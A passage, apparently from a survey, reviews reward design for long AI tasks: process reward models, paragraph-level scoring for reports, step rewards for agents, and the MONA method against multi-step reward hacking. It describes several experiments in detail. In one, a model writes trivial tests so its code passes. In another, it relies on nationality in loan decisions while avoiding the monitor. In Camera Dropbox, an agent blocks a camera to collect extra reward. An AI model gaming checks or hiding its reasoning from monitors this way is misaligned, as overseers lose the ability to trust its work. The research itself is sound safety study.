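Human labels also contain some outcome information, because Lightman and colleagues' contractors saw the correct final answer and Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw a complete reference solution. Neither experiment shows how well people judge steps when they don't know how the task should end, as when an engineer approves step 7 of a new migration.

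### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores, and what came next

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct final answers. Its technical report listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to divide general reasoning into clearly defined steps. It also had trouble checking whether each step was correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels didn't scale. A model in training would also learn to exploit a process reward model, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the reward model. The company still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

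Later work confirmed some of these difficulties. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

One response has been to use the final answer check to control how much influence a learned step scorer has. *VeriGate* does this because it assumes that a trustworthy answer check is hard to cheat, while the scorer may be biased. Another response has been to replace the learned scorer with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each type of operation has a declaration of what it accepts and returns, and software checks every step against that declaration. In the migration, a rule that times must keep their time zones would catch the mistake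 at step 7 immediately, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

Researchers have returned to step scores for mathematical proofs, for a different reason. The result to be proved is given in advance, so there is no final answer to check, and one invalid step ruins the proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to read proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This removes the need for expert labellers and for guesses based on completions. However, a proof checker can confirm only that a step follows from earlier ones, and a valid step may still be useless, like the neutral steps in Lightman and colleagues' first attempt.

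### Rewarding a report one paragraph at a time

A long report has no final answer to check, and a proof checker can't verify it. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to write better reports from one score for the whole text or from a score for each "paragraph", which is really a section averaging about 1,480 tokens. The paper calls the paragraph-scoring method SH-PRM (short-horizon process reward method).

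Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash gives each paragraph three marks from 0 to 5. Adherence is how well it keeps to the section title, coherence is how well it follows from the text before it, and relevance is how well it addresses the user's question. The reward is the average:

r = (adherence + coherence + relevance) / 3.

During training, the model writes eight versions of a paragraph from the same earlier text, and GRPO compares their rewards. If the mean reward is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a version that scores 4 gets an advantage of +2, regardless of the quality of the rest of the report. The comparison run also used GRPO, with the same training budget, but gave one score to each complete report. Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, and gave every model the same reference documents.

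| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| None, but choosing the best of eight drafts | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score per paragraph | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Average of three scores per paragraph | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

(Scores are out of 100.)

In their introduction, Xu and colleagues highlight a rise from 35.85 to 38.84 on Qwen3-32B, but 35.85 is the score of the untrained model. The matched run with one score per report reached 36.03, so the gain from their method is 2.81 points.

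Most of that gain, 2.36 points, came from replacing the judge's single overall score for each paragraph with three specific ones. Scoring paragraphs separately, with one overall score each, improved on the matched run by the other 0.45 points. On the two smaller models, paragraph scoring alone accounted for a little over half of the gain.

The choice of judging criteria also had large effects in another test. When Xu and colleagues removed relevance from the judge's three scores, Qwen3-32B fell to 35.03, below its score before training. Removing coherence gave 36.04 and removing adherence gave 36.36, both about level with the whole-report run. In that run the judge scored usability, relevance and fluency, so the main comparison also changes the judge's criteria.

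### Noise, interference and real effects

Xu and colleagues argue that a single score for the report causes a problem that more data can't easily fix. If the report's score is the sum of its paragraph scores, the update to paragraph t depends on

r(t) + R(−t),

where R(−t) is the sum of the scores of all the other paragraphs. They call this second term interference. A good second paragraph gets blamed for a bad fourth one.

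To test whether this was only noise, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B a third way. The judge still scored each paragraph on the three questions, but every paragraph received credit for the total of all the scores. They also enlarged the group of attempts to match the number of paragraphs, which should reduce noise.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 63.7 |
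| Paragraph scores, added up | 34.16 | 68.8 |
| Paragraph scores, kept separate | 35.61 | 70.6 |

On both benchmarks, keeping the scores separate worked better than adding them up. This change accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on DeepResearch Bench, but on WritingBench, which tests writing under varied instructions, about three quarters of the gain had already come from the more detailed scoring.

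The control doesn't rule out noise as an explanation for the difference, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it does. Increasing the group size in proportion to the number of paragraphs makes up for the extra noise only if paragraph scores vary independently, and they say that these scores often rise and fall together. By the variance formula given earlier, the sum of four scores with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 has ten times the variance of one score, so four times as many attempts wouldn't be enough.

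The distinction itself also has a problem. If the quality of paragraph 2 has no effect on the score of paragraph 4, then over enough attempts, fourth paragraphs will score as well after bad second paragraphs as after good ones, and their influence on the update is noise that averages out. The only part of R(−t) that doesn't average out is the real effect of a paragraph on later ones, which a trainer should usually want to keep.

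SH-PRM discards that effect along with the noise. Suppose the first paragraph of a report on bank lending defines a "small bank" by its number of branches, but the fourth needs a definition based on assets. The judge may mark the fourth paragraph down for coherence, but it won't lower the first paragraph's score. The model also can't learn from such effects during training, because it writes each paragraph after reference versions of the earlier ones and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

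A natural compromise is to credit each paragraph with its own score and all later ones, as *DeepSeekMath* did for steps of reasoning. Paragraph 4 can't affect the score of paragraph 2, so this rule would remove the irrelevant earlier scores and keep all of a paragraph's real effects. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their method with this one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a short horizon is better here or just less noisy than crediting every paragraph with the total score.

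Scores varied considerably with segment size. Qwen3-8B scored 34.26 when the report was divided into two segments, 36.95 with six, and 33.20 with eight. The eight-segment result was slightly worse than using one score for the whole report. Xu and colleagues suggest that very small segments harm the document's coherence. This is plausible, but the scores have no error bars, and the drop between six and eight segments is larger than the method's main gain on this model. Some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

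### Who judged the reports

The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and graded the finished reports. Using it for every method prevents the grader from favouring one by name, but a model trained on Gemini's detailed preferences may simply have learned to write reports that Gemini scores highly. Chen and colleagues warn about this risk across research on long tasks, where training and evaluation can rely on the same idea of progress.

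Results from a second judge were somewhat concerning. When a Qwen model graded the reports from Qwen3-8B, the paragraph-trained version still came first, but its lead over the whole-report version fell from 2.19 points to 1.19. The judges also disagreed about whether training improved insight. Gemini scored insight at 22.7 before training and 29.6 after, while the Qwen judge gave 31.5 both times.

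Three annotators ranked the reports for all 100 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They modestly preferred the new, paragraph-trained model, ranking it above the whole-report one in 56% of comparisons and above the untrained one in 60%. Xu and colleagues also report average ranks of 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72. These can't all be right, because the averages from complete rankings of three reports must add up to 6, and these add up to 6.97. The win rates imply averages of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which would make the whole-report model a much closer second.

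The gain is therefore probably real but small. It comes as much from asking the judge better questions as from shortening the horizon.

### Assistants that get step scores and a final result

Tasks for tool-using assistants usually have a final check, such as whether the assistant bought the right product. Most recent studies of these assistants keep that check and add step scores, so they test whether step scores help when there is already an end reward.

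*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen 27-billion-parameter model to score each turn of assistants with 4 or 9 billion parameters. The score depends on whether the turn respected the task's requirements, used what the assistant already knew, and made progress. In one example, an assistant that must remove a song from every playlist deletes it from one but overlooks another playlist it has already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, for a total of −0.1. Breaking a core requirement sets the score to −0.9, whatever else the turn does well. Each score affects only its own turn, while the final result still affects the whole run.

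*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses how rarely a small model succeeds early in training. In the paper's sample, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were useful in some way. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, listing information to find, operations to complete and invalid actions to avoid. The assistant then earns step rewards for meeting the positive items, with an extra reward the first time it meets each one. Although the method scores short steps, it keeps a long horizon by counting later rewards towards earlier actions.

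Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use no step judge at all. Their method, iStar, trains a second model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones. An action's reward is

β · log(probability under the second model / probability under the assistant's previous version),

where β sets the scale. An action earns a positive reward if the second model considers it more likely than the assistant did. The trainer adds an advantage based on these rewards to the usual one based on the final result.

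| Study | Test | Model size | End reward only | With step scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Average over three sets of computer tasks | 4 billion | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| | The same | 9 billion | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| | The same | 7 billion | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| | WebShop, finding and buying a product | 1.5 billion | 71.4 | 78.4 |
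| | The same | 7 billion | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop | 7 billion | 77.4 | 86.5 |
| | VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 7 billion | 86.3 | 91.7 |

(The first two rows are average scores out of 100. The rest are success rates in per cent.)

These gains are more convincing than those for written reports, because on ALFWorld, WebShop and VisualSokoban the environment determines whether the assistant succeeded. Liu and colleagues' results for conversations are weaker. They report improvements of 14% and 48% in reaching social goals, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%.

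Results from different papers can't be safely compared, even when the test has the same name. With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO method and WebShop test, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 75.0%, Liu and colleagues report 80.1%, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6%. This spread is larger than most of the gains in the table, so implementation details must matter a lot. They can even change which method does better. GiGPO, a step method that compares actions taken in the same situation, beat GRPO by 4 points in Liu and colleagues' tests but lost to it by 2.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

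Step scores can also lower performance. Zhong and colleagues tested two rival methods at both model sizes, and three of the four runs scored lower than training with only an end reward. One rival used the same 27-billion-parameter judge but had it give each turn a single label, such as "exploration" or "regression". With the smaller assistant, this method scored 44.5, against 46.3 for the end reward alone, so a strong judge wasn't enough when one label had to cover both progress and mistakes.

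### When step scores are worth adding

The evidence is strongest where success is rare. Zhang and colleagues' method learned even from groups in which every attempt had failed. On ALFWorld tasks that involve handling two objects, it succeeded 69.2% of the time after 3,840 training attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. This fits the theorems on learning from a single final verdict. But the rarity of success doesn't fully explain the gains, since Zhong and colleagues' method produced larger gains with the larger assistant, which was already better at the tasks before training.

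The theory also predicts larger benefits on longer tasks, but none of these studies tested this directly by varying only the length of a task. They do suggest that very small steps can be a mistake. In a single run of each version on WebShop, Liu and colleagues' assistant succeeded 89.1% of the time when they rewarded whole actions and 82.0% when they rewarded individual tokens.

A judge with more knowledge than the assistant is an advantage, but some assistants improved without one. iStar derives its step rewards entirely from final results, so they add no outside knowledge. Their success supports Jia and colleagues' view that outcome data often contains enough information and that ordinary algorithms use it poorly.

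Wang and colleagues had the assistant write a short assessment of its own progress before each action, which earned +0.1 if positive and −0.1 if negative. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% with only an end reward, 91.4% when it also wrote the assessments, and 96.9% when the assessments also counted as rewards. The assistant could exploit these rewards by praising itself regardless of its progress. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced them only after 40 training steps and removed them by step 80, so that the last part of training used only the end reward.

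This suggests a step judge has to be better than the assistant mainly when nothing else can correct the judge's mistakes. For the database migration, a trainer could keep the billing check, add the engineer's step scores while successful runs are rare, and give those scores less weight as successes become common. For a report with no reliable final check, the judge's mistakes would remain in the finished model.

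## Experiments on cheating that takes several steps

The studies of tool-using assistants in the previous section measured how often the assistants succeeded, not whether step scores prevent cheating that is spread over several steps. The assistant in the migration cheats this way when it writes easy tests at step 12 so that careless code will pass at step 33. Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which this kind of cheating earns more reward, and compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

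### The two objectives

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return, the discounted total of all rewards from that step onwards. MONA drops the later rewards, as purely myopic training does, but replaces them with an overseer's judgement:

r_I(i) + r_A(i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, such as a point for a command that runs without errors, and r_A is the overseer's approval of the action. In practice, a single score can contain both.

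Suppose the judge at step 12 checks only whether the tests are correct, and gives 0.9 to easy and demanding tests alike. At step 33 the assistant's code passes all the easy tests, for a reward of 1, or 60% of the demanding ones, for a reward of 0.6. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits step 12 with 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for demanding ones, so the assistant learns to write easy tests. MONA credits step 12 with 0.9 either way, so training doesn't change which kind the assistant writes. If the judge instead gives demanding tests 0.95, the assistant learns to write them under MONA, but it still learns to write easy ones under ordinary training, where the totals are 1.9 for easy tests and 1.55 for demanding ones.

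MONA doesn't have to perform worse if the approval is good enough. When the approval r_A equals the most reward the assistant could still earn after the action, r_I + r_A equals the Q* from the earlier section on shortened horizons, so MONA finds the best policy.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result that requires less of the overseer. If her approval of an action equals the reward she would get by taking over after it, an assistant trained on that approval does at least as well as she would alone. Suppose her usual conversion script gives her a 70% chance of finishing the migration, and the assistant thinks of one that would give her 85%. The assistant picks the second script, and it can make the same kind of improvement at every later step. An assistant that copied her perfectly would stay at 70%. Both results assume that the approval is exact and measure success by the reward, including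 any flaws in it.

### Which later events an agent has reason to influence

The main theorem in the paper uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if the agent could get more reward by controlling it. The diagram shows this as a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision.

An ordinary agent acting at step i has a control incentive over the situation and the reward at every step from i to the end, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

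In the migration, the tests at step 12 affect the situation at step 33, which affects the reward there. MONA leaves these effects in place, because easy tests still help careless code pass, but it stops the reward at step 33 from counting for step 12.

The assistant still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will help, so Ngo's objection about manipulated overseers applies. But it has no incentive to use earlier steps to set up high approval later.

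The theorem describes what training rewards, so it can't guarantee how a model will behave. A step the overseer likes for good reasons might happen to set up a cheat, which the assistant could then finish in one step. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for cheats, because long cheats that look good are hard to find by accident. A model might also cheat over several steps because of goals or a "character" it acquired in other training.

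### Writing the tests you will be judged by

The coding task is a two-step version of the easy tests in the migration. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to solve it. A frozen copy of Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues also ran the code on separate, high-quality tests that were not used in training.

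Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds. Flash was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve its performance.

Both versions began to write better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary one was already writing narrower tests. One problem was to write code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary version tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

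By about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was cheating openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, so its code could pass every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA version's code sorted the list. Later, the ordinary version's code returned a fixed answer. The ordinary version got a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on the separate tests.

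Some details of the set-up encouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the length penalty favours returning a list unchanged over sorting it. The reward for tests also counted only a tenth as much as the reward for code. Under ordinary training, a zero from the judge for the repeated tests would have lowered the model's total reward by at most 0.1, and the model could have made up for that by passing more of them. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, so a reward for code can't outweigh a bad mark for tests.

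The experiment mostly supports the myopic half of MONA. The judge's idea of a good test didn't include coverage, so its approval involved little foresight. MONA did better mainly because it didn't teach the model to write bad tests. The researchers confirmed that both versions tried multi-step cheating during training, so the MONA version could have learned it.

### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second task, Flash decides in two steps whether to accept loan applications. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any discussion of it. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for that decision and −1 for any other, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

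The ordinary version scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, its score dropped sharply, so its decisions did depend on nationality. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality barely affected its score. The results were similar across five random seeds.

In the 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers added that they had once mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary version still relied on nationality without mentioning it. They think Flash tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training, which affected what it tried. If so, leaving out the penalty for mentioning nationality isn't enough to make a model's stated reasons honest.

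The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera sees the box and ends the episode. But the agent earns 1 point for every box in the hole and loses only 0.01 for each move, so it scores higher if it first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view and then pushes both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 10 moves, it earns 0.90, while a cheat that takes 25 moves earns 1.75.

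In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

The ideal approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, so it rated each move at every point by how good it was for the intended solution. The 0% is therefore a best case. Farquhar and colleagues also tried approval with random errors. Moderate errors made the agent less reliable but still useful. With very large errors, the agent cheated more than it did with no approval at all, though without approval it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

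The researchers started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, to test whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never discovered the cheat. This agent unlearned the cheat and learned the intended behaviour in about the same number of steps as an agent starting from scratch.

The paper also describes a fourth task, in which training with a long horizon rewarded cheating but didn't reliably produce it. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, and earned more when they did, but then went back to bidding honestly, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that long episodes and two agents learning at once made the training too difficult.

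### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to judge each action better by checking what happens next. For example, she could let a frozen copy of the assistant finish the job after each action and use the copy's final reward as her approval of that action. The assistant in training could then no longer cooperate with its future self, because the frozen copy would take the remaining steps.

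When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, the decisions came to depend on nationality again, because the assistant had learned to influence the frozen model instead.

The migration shows why this is likely. Suppose the frozen assistant writes honest but imperfect code, which passes 95% of easy tests and 60% of demanding ones. If the approval for step 12 is the frozen assistant's later result, easy tests earn 0.95 and demanding ones 0.60. Easy tests, the first half of the cheat, are therefore rewarded more even though the frozen assistant isn't trying to cheat. The approval restores to step 12 the later reward that myopic training had removed.

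MONA therefore can't use the step scores from the previous section that are easiest to produce, because Math-Shepherd and similar methods derive them from final results, which MONA has to exclude. The same concern applies to hindsight feedback, in which raters see a simulated result before they score an action.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly in order from the safest to one that is the same as ordinary training.

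| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the task herself, and asks whether the action would help her | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the assistant continues, without seeing what it does | She can still be mistaken or misled about that action |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from cheating |
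| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses her result | The assistant can steer her into completing a cheat without noticing |
| The assistant finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses its result | The assistant can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
| She uses the assistant's real result and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The assistant can learn every cheat that ordinary training rewards |

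They expect the second way to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It lets the assistant follow plans that the overseer couldn't have thought of, as long as she can see why each action helps. The engineer who gives step 7 a low score because she remembers how billing works is also judging whether an action helps.

The order rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. The loan experiment shows that the fourth way can fail when the frozen model takes the overseer's place, but the researchers left a full comparison to future work. The third way is the hardest to rank because a good research team might explain the cheat to the overseer, while a prediction market gives her only a price.

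### Choosing a horizon in between

A trainer can also choose a horizon between MONA and ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The trainer counts the rewards from M steps, starting with the current one, and then adds the overseer's approval for the point the task has reached:

r_I(i) + γ·r_I(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_I(i+M−1) + r_A(end of the window).

With M = 1 this is MONA, and with M equal to the length of the episode it is ordinary training. M excludes rewards beyond a set number of steps, whereas a discount factor γ only shrinks them. The easy tests at step 12 lead to a reward 21 steps later. At step 12, that reward still counts for about 0.11 of its value if γ = 0.9 and there is no limit. With M = 10 it counts for nothing, even if γ = 1 and nearer rewards count in full.

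In Camera Dropbox, longer windows generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to cheat. The less accurate the approval was, the longer the window had to be for the agent to do the task at all. Even with large errors in the approval, some window lengths gave good performance without cheating.

The safe window length depended on how complicated the cheat was. In a modified grid, where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the window could be longer without the agent learning to cheat. Developers usually won't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

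A window also doesn't completely exclude later rewards. With M = 10, training for step 12 counts rewards up to step 21, but the assistant's behavior at step 21 is trained on rewards up to step 30. Those later rewards can change what the assistant does after step 12, and so which action looks best at step 12. The researchers expect this indirect effect to be milder than the effect of later rewards in ordinary training, but they say it is hard to predict.

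As with the discount factors earlier, a longer window doesn't always improve performance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better path looks worse over two steps.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers. In the coding task, the length penalty, which is separate from MONA, discourages this somewhat because hard-coding ten answers usually takes more code than solving an easy problem.

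Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent cheating more easily when it takes one step rather than several. An agent has fewer options in a single action, and it can't first spend several steps weakening the checks or moving into a situation that nobody understands. This argument depends on steps being small enough to judge, and they should also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in one. A very capable system might need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

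A second drawback is that MONA will nearly always score lower on the reward measured in training, because ordinary training optimizes the total reward directly and MONA doesn't. In the coding task, the researchers had a separate set of good tests, which let them show that the lower-scoring model was better. A developer without such tests would see only that MONA had scored worse.

MONA also prevents an assistant from learning good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have given it a low score, so a program trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it.

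AlphaGo's surprising move was good because Go has a perfect reward, which is whether the program wins or loses. When the reward has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may score highly because it is brilliant or because it exploits a flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Training with MONA gives up both kinds of strategy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much good and harm the unforeseen strategies could do, and how likely training is to find each kind. A developer would probably lose more than she gained by using MONA for a migration with a reliable billing check. MONA is better suited to an assistant that runs a company's finances for months and writes the reports people use to judge it.

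Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of 2025. They thought people could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward before it did serious harm, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't accept even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria to spread. Their advice therefore depends on how well people can detect cheating and how much damage it can do, and both can change as assistants take on longer work.

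### Follow-up work in 2026

The experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer experiments used a tiny grid world. Nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on a language model doing tasks with dozens of steps, although developers now routinely use ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that long.

Heath, an independent researcher, reran the simpler version of Camera Dropbox, which needs no neural network, and then replaced the ideal approval with a learned overseer made of two small classifiers. One predicts the probability that a move is part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it is part of cheating. The agent's reward is the first probability minus the second.

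In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because the agent could hardly push a box into a hole, and cheating also required it to block a camera first. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may not have had time to learn. Heath acknowledges both problems, and that most of the results come from single runs.

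The learned overseer also had an advantage, because training the second classifier required somebody to know what cheating looks like. MONA's main appeal is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise the cheat, and Heath's experiment doesn't test that.

Other work on reward hacking has mostly dealt with single steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves cheating over several actions to future research, but suggests that the problem may get worse on longer tasks.

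*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that a longer horizon doesn't necessarily lead to more elaborate cheating. The researchers first trained a model on single replies, and then on whole conversations with a simulated user. During training on conversations, the reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. The model exploited the reward model in much the same ways as before, for example by asking several questions at once. MONA wouldn't have prevented this, because each of those replies earned its high score on its own.

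## Developers' reports: from short training tasks to long work

Developers could avoid much of this trade-off if an assistant could learn long work from short tasks alone. Short tasks provide frequent, informative feedback and leave little room for cheating over several steps. But the skills an assistant learns from them may not carry over to a 40-step migration or a job that takes days.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a well-known forecast partly on the assumption that longer work could need much more expensive training. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy:

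training computation = computation per second of thinking × effective horizon × number of samples.

The effective horizon is the average amount of experience, measured in seconds of human-speed thinking, that a trainer needs to tell whether a change to the model helped. Lengthening it from one second to one hour means training takes 3,600 times as much compute. Cotra's scenarios ranged from seconds to years, so the choice of horizon could change the compute estimate about a millionfold.

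Since then AI systems have learned to finish much longer tasks, and some developers have described how they train for them.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

The most widely used measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and averages their successful times on each. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

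This is another sense of "horizon", the time a task takes people. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. This horizon also doesn't measure how far apart actions and rewards were in the agent's training.

METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to test the latest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) said that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks these models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

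METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The article also reports that the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, a model would get from GPT-5's figure to 16 hours in about 11 months, and METR posted its warning after nine.

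These figures apply best to work that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR also warns that it times people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task may take an experienced employee much less time. Agents also do worse when people judge their work as a whole.

AI assistants can therefore now do long tasks, at least those with clear scoring. The chart can't show whether this ability came from training on long tasks or from getting better at short ones.

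### Why predicting the next word can produce long, coherent work

Next-word training has the shortest feedback of all. The model reads some text and gives each possible next token a probability. The trainer immediately scores the probability it gave the actual next token, and later text doesn't change that score. Yet models that learned mostly this way can write long, coherent programs and arguments.

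The mathematics explains part of this. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model that got every factor right would also get the probability of every complete document right, including its long-range structure. Training it over a longer horizon would not make it any better at imitating text.

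The feedback is short, but each prediction can depend on a very long text. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective novel, a model has to keep track of clues from hundreds of pages. In engineers' logs, a backup often comes just before a risky change, so a model that learns to predict the logs also learns to make backups. The engineers had already learned why backups matter, perhaps by losing data, so the model can copy the habit without discovering it from a reward at step 40.

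Training on later tokens can change the model's calculations at earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the prediction at token 5,000 uses intermediate results from token 100, so reducing an error at token 5,000 can change how the model computes those results. This training can't teach the model to choose a token 100 that makes later tokens easier to predict, because a person already wrote that token.

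The guarantee weakens when the model writes its own text. Suppose it misplaces at most a share ε of its probability at each token. After T tokens, the chance that it has left the human pattern is at most Tε. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 10% after 100 tokens and 100% after 1,000. Once the model has made a mistake that no person would make, its training text may contain nothing similar to learn from.

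### Small gains on each step

Making errors rarer can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish. If each step goes right with probability q, independently of the others, and the run fails at the first mistake, half of all runs survive for

n = ln(0.5) / ln(q) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − q) steps.

| Chance that each step goes right | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 80% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
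| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an assistant's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it allows runs ten times as long. An assistant that gets 99% of steps right, and notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, can go as far as one that gets 99.9% right. A developer could therefore lengthen the tasks an assistant can finish without training it on long ones.

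METR's results suggest that random slips are only part of the problem. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the failures must come from something the model couldn't do or consistently misunderstood, so reducing random slips wouldn't fix them.

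### Chains of short problems

Motwani and colleagues created long training tasks inexpensively by chaining easy mathematics problems together. Training on these chains improved their model's performance on longer chains and also on harder, competition-level problems, where its score roughly doubled in the best case.

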